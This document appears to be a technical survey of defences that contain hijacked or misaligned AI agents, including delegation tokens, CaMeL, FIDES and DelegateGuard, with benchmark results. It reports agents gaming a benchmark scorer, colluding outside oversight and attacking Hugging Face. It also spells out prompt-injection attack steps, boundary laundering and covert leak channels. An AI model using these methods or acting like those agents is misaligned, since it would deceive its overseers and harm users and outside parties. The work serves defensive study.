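Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for later steps in a chain. Suppose the payment service consists of several smaller programs. The one that receives the agent's access token exchanges it for a token that specifies the transaction, such as a payment of €1,200 to the printer. The other programs receive only this second token. A thief who finds it in a log file can't use it to authorise a larger amount or another payment. To call a different company, the service can exchange the transaction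 token for a new access token through the two companies' authorisation servers.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also bars the language model from seeing any credential. Clicking "allow" in an agent's own window counts as authorisation only if it leads to a grant from the authorisation server, so a hijacked agent's claim that the user agreed isn't enough. The draft doesn't cover how to turn a task into a list of permissions, and it sets no format for policies. The company still has to decide on its 20 suppliers and its ceilings.

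AAuth is a newer protocol for agents that uses signed requests instead of bearer tokens. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, an agent can extend the delegation chain only through a central service called the Person Server, which holds the history of delegations. If a service can't refresh the keys it uses to check signatures, it should keep using its saved copies for up to 24 hours. This keeps honest agents working through an outage, but a withdrawn key could also keep working for up to a day. KYA-OS instead has verifiers refuse requests when they can't reach the revocation list.

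Kasselman and colleagues build on the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for revocation, which is final. The foundation's AuthZEN standard defines how an enforcement point queries a decision server about whether to allow a request, but it doesn't cover delegation. NIST's contribution, the draft concept paper from February, sets no requirements. Zagidulin and Caballero's working group approved their evaluation on 17 November 2026, but the Decentralized Identity Foundation's steering committee must still approve it.

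### What Anthropic does in its own products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the limits around Claude Cowork, which works on files on a user's computer. Claude's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead gets a token with reduced permissions for that session. The company can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access.

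A list of approved destinations is not enough to prevent data theft, as a failure in Cowork shows. Cowork was allowed to connect to Anthropic's servers because it can't work without them. An outside researcher reported a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved.

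Anthropic concluded that approving an address amounts to granting every function available there. Its filter now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. Previously, the filter approved the destination without checking the particular request, a mistake similar to the one Mellafe Zuvic describes.

Anthropic adds that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text and returning only structured facts, as long as the main agent trusts those facts no more than the original text.

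*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a team of 1,000 agents spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, connected only to a gateway that passed its requests to the model, a code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

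These controls surround the team and each agent's workspace, but the article describes no comparable limits on what one agent may ask of another. The researchers used instructions to make one agent the leader of 999 helpers, and they list the same tools for every agent. All the agents could write to the database where the team kept its tasks and notes, so a hijacked helper could have left misleading notes for the others. A program checked each proof before accepting it, which limited the possible damage. Payments come with no such proof, so a company that organised its finance agents this way would need to restrict who can write instructions for whom.

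### The cost of a check and the cost of adding one

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes about 2.6 microseconds to decide whether to allow a call and 5.4 to issue a narrower token. Checking the million daily actions in the earlier example would take about 2.6 seconds of computing. Running the broker on another machine would add a network delay longer than the check itself, but still much shorter than the time a model needs to choose an action.

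Fixed checks are fast enough to run on every call, but judging content with a model takes far longer. VotalAI's commercial product includes a model that inspects requests, taking about 190 milliseconds for each one. A million inspections would take about 53 hours of computing time.

Most of the effort is manual, because somebody has to write rules for every tool and keep them up to date. The broker accepts only pairs of tools and resources, so developers would have to translate each real call into that form. This is easy for a payment but much harder for a coding agent's command to run a file. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected their broker to any of the frameworks they examined.

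Developers also have to make sure that no call bypasses ScopeGate. ScopeGate can run inside the agent's application, beside it as a separate program, or at a gateway that many agents share. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the version inside the application. In that version, if a developer adds a tool and forgets to connect it to ScopeGate, the tool is unprotected. A gateway can be harder to bypass if the network blocks every other route, but it has to interpret the arguments of every tool in the company.

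The connecting code can fail too. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up, but the network filter it had written itself failed. Every company that adds per-call authorisation to a framework by hand has to write and test similar code. Framework makers could write it once for everyone and block all payments and deletions until the developer supplies a policy. But a new user's first agent would then fail when it first tried either action, and the user might switch to a framework that allowed it.

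## How well do these designs contain a hijacked agent in tests?

Researchers test these designs by planting an attacker's text in something an agent reads and counting how often the attack succeeds. These counts mix results that the design guarantees with results that only an experiment can establish. If a policy gives an agent no way to write to outside addresses, and every action passes through a working enforcement point, planted text cannot make the agent send data outside, so a test of this can only reveal bugs. Researchers need experiments to measure how often agents misuse the authority they do have and how much legitimate work the limits prevent.

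### Access control and a poisoned record

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a system in which an orchestrator directs two sub-agents. One queries a staff database and the other sends email. The database has a public table and a private one that contains social security numbers. The database agent can reach the private table only when the person using the system has the right to see it, so an attacker without that right gets nothing by asking. The attack waits for somebody who has it:

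1. The attacker puts instructions in a text field of the public table.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the poisoned field and fetches the social security numbers.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the email agent sends the numbers.

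The access control worked as designed. Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's would not have helped, because both were allowed to read the private table. A grant limited to this task could have excluded that table, since departments are in the public one.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions, one that named the database's tables and one that did not. They tested each version with five user questions and three database sizes, running each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model.

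| Model | Average runs per successful leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–56 |
| o4-mini | one leak in all 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks |

Sonnet 4 did worse when the attack method changed. In a system without an email agent, the attack instructed it to copy the numbers into the public table, and it sometimes did so, in one setting about once in 78 runs. It also leaked data once every 6 to 16 runs as an orchestrator when GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents. The smaller model had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator no longer detected it as an attack.

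An attack with a low success rate per question can still be likely to succeed over many questions. If 100 employees each ask one question a day that touches the poisoned record, an attack that works once in 500 questions has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within five days.

### What DelegateGuard checks

DelegateGuard is an enforcement point built for agents that delegate. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define a grant as

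G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r).

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, and L is the set of labels on the data it may move, such as "confidential contract". O is the set of permitted operations, S is the set of permitted destinations, d is how many more levels of delegation it allows, and r records whether somebody has revoked it. An action goes ahead only if:

- the agent making the request is h;
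- the action's purpose falls within p;
- the operation is in O;
- every label on the data is in L;
- the destination is in S;
- neither this grant nor any grant above it has been revoked.

Delegation follows a version of Niyikiza's subset rule. The new grant's purpose, labels, operations and destinations must all lie within the old grant's, and its d must be lower. The check doesn't use a language model. A trusted component called the adapter writes the first grant from the user's task, and the software that fetches data is supposed to attach the labels.

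The tests use five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing customer notes. Each has one legitimate destination. The attacker asks the agent to send data outside, create a sub-agent with extra authority, or act after its grant has been revoked. The request arrives in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked tasks, each with a harmless counterpart.

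DelegateGuard refused all 45 forbidden requests made by a script and allowed all 45 harmless ones. It also gave the right answers for 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron's archive. Tran-Truong and colleagues present both results as checks that the code follows its specification. The size of the archive adds little, because DelegateGuard reads the labels and not the emails.

Two small open models then replaced the script. Under attack, Qwen2.5-7B requested what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. These counts measure how easily small models follow planted instructions. DelegateGuard refused all of the requests, as its rule guarantees.

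In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents could exchange messages, see why a request had failed and retry once. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the legitimate destination for data is a comment that outsiders can read.

Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so DelegateGuard failed in every code-review run and in none of the others. The 20% leak rate is the share of the benchmark's workflows that have a public destination, and the same software would have had a leak rate of zero on a benchmark without code review.

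### Why a permitted public channel leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues also wrote 26 attacks of six types to test the limits of the rule. Four types use only authority the agent already has. For example, an agent declares that secret data carries no label, or forwards something another agent left in shared memory. The researchers compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless tasks wrongly blocked (of 5) |
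|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on which labels may go where | 3 | 0 |
| Search of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard and a plain list of allowed destinations leaked the same three secrets, all through code-review comments. The paper's Proposition 1 explains why a better grant would not have helped. It covers any monitor that decides by the agent, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history of the grant, but ignores a message's content and length. If an agent may write to a destination that outsiders can read, such a monitor lets at least one harmless message through. If the text of that message is replaced with a secret and nothing else changes, the monitor's inputs are the same, so it lets the secret through too.

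Reliable labels would prevent the swap if the destination weren't allowed to receive data with the secret's label. In the code-review workflow, the destination is allowed to, because the reviewing agent needs details of an unpublished vulnerability to write its comment. The caterer's false claim likewise gets past the invoice company's payment service because the service is allowed to receive data with the claim's label.

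Searching the outgoing text stopped every leak but blocked four of the five harmless tasks, because those tasks legitimately send the same data to the user or to an internal record. The test was also easier than real use, because the search looked for a marker that the researchers had planted in the secret, whereas a hijacked agent could reword or encode a real secret.

### Where the grant helps, and what one mistake costs

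DelegateGuard tied with the allowlist earlier but outperformed it in two other situations: when a sub-agent tries to send its result to the usual destination after the user has cancelled the task, and when an agent sends the wrong data to a permitted destination. The researchers tried each in five workflows. The allowlist let all ten actions through because the destination was still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused all ten. DelegateGuard relies on correct labels to catch the wrong data, however, and an agent in the 26 attacks could remove them.

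All these results assume a good first grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when the adapter makes a mistake. After they added one outside address to the grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send anything, blocked all 45 harmless tasks instead. A company would soon notice those mistakes, but it could run for months with the extra address before an attacker used it.

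### Planning before reading

DelegateGuard limits what a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, also try to stop an attacker's text from controlling the agent's actions. Researchers have tested both on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 70 tools and 97 user tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack account, bank and travel service. An attacker's goal might be to have the agent email a security code to a stranger. Later versions of AgentDojo pair each user task with every attack goal in the same environment, which gives 949 attacked cases. The benchmark counts how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task.

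CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that contains all the tool calls the task may need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, a "quarantined" model without tools extracts it.
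4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

CaMeL's designers call the records capabilities, but the records describe data and don't grant access to resources. A sentence in an invoice can change the amount that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a payment to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The policy in the fourth step is meant to catch altered values. It applies to one call at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that this makes it hard to express a rule about a whole run, such as that an agent must eventually close every incident ticket.

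### Labels that spread

FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, give each piece of data two labels. One says whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When an agent combines x and y, the result is untrusted if either part is, and

readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

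Once the model has read something untrusted, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. A policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. Another blocks messages to anyone who isn't on the list of readers.

Under these rules an ordinary agent could do very little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. A policy might accept a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model as safe, since an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit. The formal guarantee covers data that the agent copies directly, but someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may still learn something from their sequence.

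Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with and without the policies. The attack counts leave out cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the last column is a simple average over the four environments.

| | Successful attacks | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
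| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stop the attacks with either agent. The hidden variables recover about eight points of the lost usefulness here, and more with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

The zeros are partly due to how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know which fields future attackers will choose.

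Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involve reading a file and acting on its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The invoice company's whole task is of this kind.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) retested the FIDES policy with GPT-4o, but without the hidden variables. Successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 1.0%, and completed tasks from 79.0% to 32.2%. The paper also tested a policy that checks whether the user requested the action and where the action's target came from, instead of considering everything the agent has read. Under this policy, 0.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.3% of its tasks.

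### Checking where an argument came from

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds a similar check into a capability system. An agent must request a signed token for each tool and state its purpose. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request or a field the company controls. If it appears only in a document the agent has read, the policy engine refuses to issue the token. An agent can pass a sub-agent a token for the same action and resource, with no more time or calls than its own token has left.

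Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the design on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

Without an attack, the agents completed 3 to 12 percentage points fewer tasks than before, a much smaller loss than with FIDES. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 74.9% of its AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. The researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, while a model generated Progent's for each task, so the comparison is partly between human-written and model-written policies.

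Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. In the rest, the enforcement code worked, but the people who wrote the policy had failed to protect an argument or to mark a field as untrusted. Unlike most companies, they had the advantage of reading descriptions of all the tasks beforehand. They finalized the policies before the tests began and ran each test once.

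Neither benchmark involves delegation. The paper tests it only in small scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a sub-agent's authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. At the invoice company, AgentCap would refuse the forger's account number, which appears only in an invoice. It would probably allow the payment to the caterer, whose name is also in the company's list of suppliers.

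### Protected agents that instruct each other

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents use it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent their own copies of CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outsider.

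The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data and followed their programs. The orchestrator's program then put the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a source of untrusted data, if users can request tasks that put one tool's result into the next agent's instructions.

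The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data, although its program can pass the data to tools.

To measure the effect, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and ran all 949 attacked cases on five models.

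| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separate copies of CaMeL did so through boundary laundering. This was rare, but AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to exploit it. An attacker who knows how the agents pass on their results can target it deliberately, as the example with Julie shows.

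The drop in task completion was larger. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by about another 3 points on average. The current interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies between values, so the software doesn't yet fully enforce the rule behind the guarantee.

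Peters-Gill and colleagues also repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack with CaMeL in each agent, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 45%. The better evidence is CaMeL's design, which doesn't let the database agent add a query to its program after reading the poisoned record, as the attack requires.

### Choosing among permitted steps

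A program written in advance may need branches for things the agent could meet on the way, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, describes an attack it calls "branch steering", in which an attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicks on the advertisement while still following its program.

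*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 101 tasks. They succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents that used separate privileged and quarantined models to keep the attacker's text away from the planner. The researchers then narrowed the authority of each step by fixing in advance which values and destinations each branch could use. This reduced the success rate to 0%, and the agents still completed 97% of harmless tasks.

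Other tasks can't be planned in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. CaMeL completed none of those six, according to *DRIFT* (2025). AgentDojo therefore overstates how useful such designs would be to someone who asks an agent to work through a to-do list. CaMeL again lost much of its usefulness on AgentDyn's 60 tasks, all of which require replanning.

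### Fixed attacks, small models and scripted agents

AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer work on some recent models, so a defence has nothing to prevent. *APPA* (2026) left the benchmark out of its evaluation for this reason. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 AgentDojo cases on GPT-5.6 Luna without a defence, and every attack failed.

A model then rewrote the 40 cases. The new attacks stayed on the subject of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding a tool call. Seven succeeded against the undefended model and one against CaMeL. With CaMeL, however, Luna completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which has a model remove suspicious instructions from the text, let three attacks through but allowed 90% of the tasks to be completed. It can't guarantee that it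 will stop attacks that are worded differently.

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the model and benchmark match. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded in 25.2% of AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases in the retest of the FIDES policy and 45.6% in the AgentCap paper. The scoring can also mislead. In a case from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an attacker planted a recommendation for a second hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted and quoted the reviews, but AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the second hotel's name appeared in the answer.

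A design that works with well-defined tools may have little effect without them. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that run shell commands, and tested them on 200 attacked cases for each of five models. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. One likely reason is that a single shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to limit an agent's actions with a policy on commands.

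Nearly all these experiments use attacks written without studying the defence being tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers who adapt to defences inside the model can raise their success rate from near zero to over 90%. In its preliminary test of one defence outside the model, the success rate was 4.2% with the fixed attack and 2.6% with the adaptive one. That fits the idea that rewording an attack doesn't get it past checks in ordinary code, but the test did not include CaMeL.

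The small models in the DelegateGuard study probably follow crude instructions more often than current models would, but they may also make the protected system look safer than it is. When DelegateGuard refused to send private email to an outside address, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the request. A more capable hijacked agent could look for a permitted channel that outsiders can read. In a further check with four models, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 11% of attacked runs and Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger, leaked in 20%, again only through code-review comments.

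Tests with scripted agents can confirm that DelegateGuard refuses the requests in the script, but scripted agents don't search for new attacks. A hijacked agent with an afternoon and 20 genuine suppliers to pay may find combinations of permitted actions that the script leaves out.

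## What happens when agents are misaligned or cooperate against the rules?

In nearly all of those tests, the harm begins with text from an outsider. A misaligned agent can cause harm without such text, so defences that track where instructions came from are much less useful against it. CaMeL, for example, keeps untrusted documents away from the model that writes the plan. If that model has goals its principals don't want, it can write a harmful step into the plan, and the interpreter will treat the step as part of the user's request. Limits on authority still work, but they usually apply to each agent separately, and agents can work together.

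### Programs that report to their makers

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when people began to run other people's programs on private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program whose author the customer may not trust. Even if the service can access only the data it is given, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

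Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds, all of which have equivalents for agents.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | a file that the service writes and its owner later reads | a shared database of notes |
| Legitimate | the bill for the service, which its owner receives | the wording of an email to a supplier |
| Covert | the load on the computer, which another program can measure | the timing of tool calls |

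The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined. Lampson also proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces that decision, for instance by slowing the program down so that its speed reveals nothing.

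These channels can carry more than one might expect. Suppose an agent pays 20 suppliers the correct amounts but chooses the order of the payments. There are 20! possible orders, so its choice can carry

log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits,

while a 16-digit card number needs only about 53. An accomplice who sees the bank statement and knows the code could read the number from it. The payment service can mask this channel by sorting the payments alphabetically before it sends them. Masking the wording of an email is much harder, since the agent's job is to write it.

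According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow systems unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

### Boebert's objection to capabilities

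In 1984 Boebert argued that a plain capability machine could not keep secret information from reaching people without clearance. The argument concerns two rules that together keep secrets from moving to lower security levels. A program may read only data at or below its own level, and it may write only to places at or above that level.

Miller and colleagues describe the attack with two programs, Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level. Each level has one segment of memory.

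1. The system gives Alice a capability to write to the low segment, as the rules allow.
2. Alice stores this capability in the low segment itself.
3. Bob, who may read the low segment, finds the capability there and takes it.
4. Bob reads a secret from the high segment and uses Alice's capability to write it to the low one.

The attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so Bob can read the data in the low segment without receiving any capability stored there. Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data, such as those whose capabilities are ordinary strings of bits.

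Miller and Shapiro show how to build a one-way connection out of ordinary objects. One object only accepts an integer, another only returns the latest integer, and neither passes on capabilities. The low program gets the first object and the high program gets the second. They also quote Boebert, who later called the 1984 paper "no more than an offhand remark", though other researchers had cited it for years as proof that capabilities could not confine programs.

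Boebert's attack is a serious problem for AI agents because they communicate in text and their bearer tokens are text. If a low-level agent writes its token in a note and a high-level agent reads it, the high-level agent can use the token to write secrets where the low-level agent can read them. Niyikiza, and Kasselman and colleagues, propose keeping tokens out of the model's reach and tying them to keys. This restores the separation between capabilities and data, but the agents can still pass on what they know.

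### What the proofs of confinement cover

Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the customer doesn't trust. The calculator may give wrong answers, but the customer can see that no wires come out of it. In software, the customer takes the code from the manufacturer and supplies all the program's connections. This doesn't work if the manufacturer offers a program that is already running, because the customer can't tell what it is connected to.

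A company that uses an agent hosted by another firm is in the second position. Even if the company runs the agent's software itself, the language model often runs on the provider's computers. The company then has to trust the provider or accept that the agent isn't confined.

EROS, a research operating system begun in 1991, automated the inspection of a program's connections. A component called the constructor holds a program's code and its initial capabilities. Anyone who wants to start the program can first learn whether it will be confined, as EROS's main developer, Jonathan Shapiro, explained in a mailing-list message (Shapiro, 2005). The check also covers the other programs that the program depends on. EROS also had "weak" capabilities. Any capability that a program reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the program can explore many objects this way without finding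 a capability that lets it write (Heiser, 2002, lecture notes).

Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof in 2000 that this mechanism enforces confinement in a mathematical model of the system. The proof assumes that the program passed the initial checks and that the kernel, the core of the operating system, behaves like the model. It does not cover covert channels. Shapiro later wrote that model checking, an automated search through a program's possible states, had confirmed that the real code matched the model, but that bugs were still possible.

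In 2013, *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, extended this kind of proof to the 8,830 lines of C code that make up a working kernel. Their threat model, in which all programs running on the kernel are malicious and "acting in concert", fits colluding agents well. The kernel divides programs into partitions, and a computer-checked proof shows that information flows between partitions only where the configuration allows it. The result depends on authority confinement, which *seL4 Enforces Integrity* defines as the rule that authority may not spread to other programs unless that spread is explicitly authorized.

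The proof by Murray and colleagues assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. The first program to run must also set up the partitions properly. The proof does not cover timing channels. In one that the paper describes, a program makes a system call just before its turn ends, so it runs over and delays the next partition. The proof builds on an earlier one that took about 25 person-years.

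Even a perfect kernel would allow every flow its configuration permits. If a company connects two agents because their work requires it, the kernel will deliver their messages, including those that help them break the rules.

### Two harmless grants that add up

Suppose the invoice company adds a payroll agent, which reads salaries but can't contact anyone outside the company, and a correspondence agent, which emails suppliers but can't read salaries. Neither can leak salaries alone, but if they can exchange messages, the payroll agent can send salaries to the correspondence agent, which can email them to a stranger. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, each agent acts as the other's proxy.

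In OMNI-LEAK, an attacker had to trick a similar pair of agents into leaking data. Misaligned agents could do so deliberately. An enforcement point might see only an authorised read, an internal message and an authorised email. If it ignores the email's content, it can't distinguish a secret from a harmless message to the same permitted destination, which is the limit proved for DelegateGuard.

For a larger group, let Rᵢ be the secrets that agent i can read and Wⱼ the outside destinations that agent j can write to. The group can leak every pair in

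F = ⋃ (Rᵢ × Wⱼ), taken over all i and j where messages can travel from i to j.

The case i = j covers what an agent can leak alone. If ten agents each read a different secret and write to a different outside address, they can leak ten combinations of secret and address when isolated and 100 when all connected.

A shared service can connect a whole group of agents at once. An administrator could block direct connections between all 719,400 pairs of 1,200 agents (1,200 × 1,199 / 2), but every pair could still communicate if all the agents can read from and write to the same cache.

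This changes which of Miller's bounds a company should use. Miller and Shapiro recommend the pessimistic one, TA, for reasoning about possible adversaries. When a company can't rule out that its agents will cooperate against the rules, it should treat them all as adversaries and rely only on the known behaviour of ordinary software.

To separate a secret from the outside world, the company has to cut or filter every route between them. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of links it must cut equals the largest number of routes that share no link. If the payroll agent can reach the correspondence agent by three routes that share no link, one through the orchestrator, one through a notes database and one through a package cache, the company must cut at least three links.

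It could also make the connection one-way, as the rules for security levels do. The correspondence agent could send questions to the payroll agent but get nothing back. The salaries couldn't leak by this route, but the correspondence agent couldn't answer an employee who emailed to ask about a payslip.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of agents combined their authority in this way during a test at OpenAI. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking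 for ways to cheat.

The agents installed software from a shared internal service. Some noticed signs of other agents there and started leaving messages on it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, five days after the first message, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

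The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the answers alone would probably have passed.

The group developed a division of labour. One agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. No person or company had authorised this delegation. The agents needed no tokens to delegate, because each one used authority it already had or had gained for itself.

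Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks but would give the group useful information. A penalty that falls only on an agent's own score doesn't deter an agent that will do this.

Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against reading too much into such figures, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. The foundation also says there is no evidence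 so far that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The report's general findings are more reliable than its exact percentages.

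### What least privilege would have changed

An administrator reviewing these agents' permissions might have found nothing to remove. The agents needed to install software, and Wijk and colleagues note that the minimal permissions for installing it were enough to send messages. The shared service was not built to hide one user's activity from another. The agents could therefore communicate, even though their list of permissions didn't show it.

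To apply least authority in Miller's sense, OpenAI would have had to ask what the agents could bring about through the service. It could have closed this channel by giving each agent a separate copy of the service, or a fixed collection of packages that no agent could alter. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also communicated in other ways, so closing this channel might only have delayed them.

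Tighter network limits might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face even if the agents were already communicating. OpenAI had set up separate machines as the agents' targets for the test, and Hugging Face was not an assigned target. But the limits would have helped only if they held against hundreds of agents trying to get past them.

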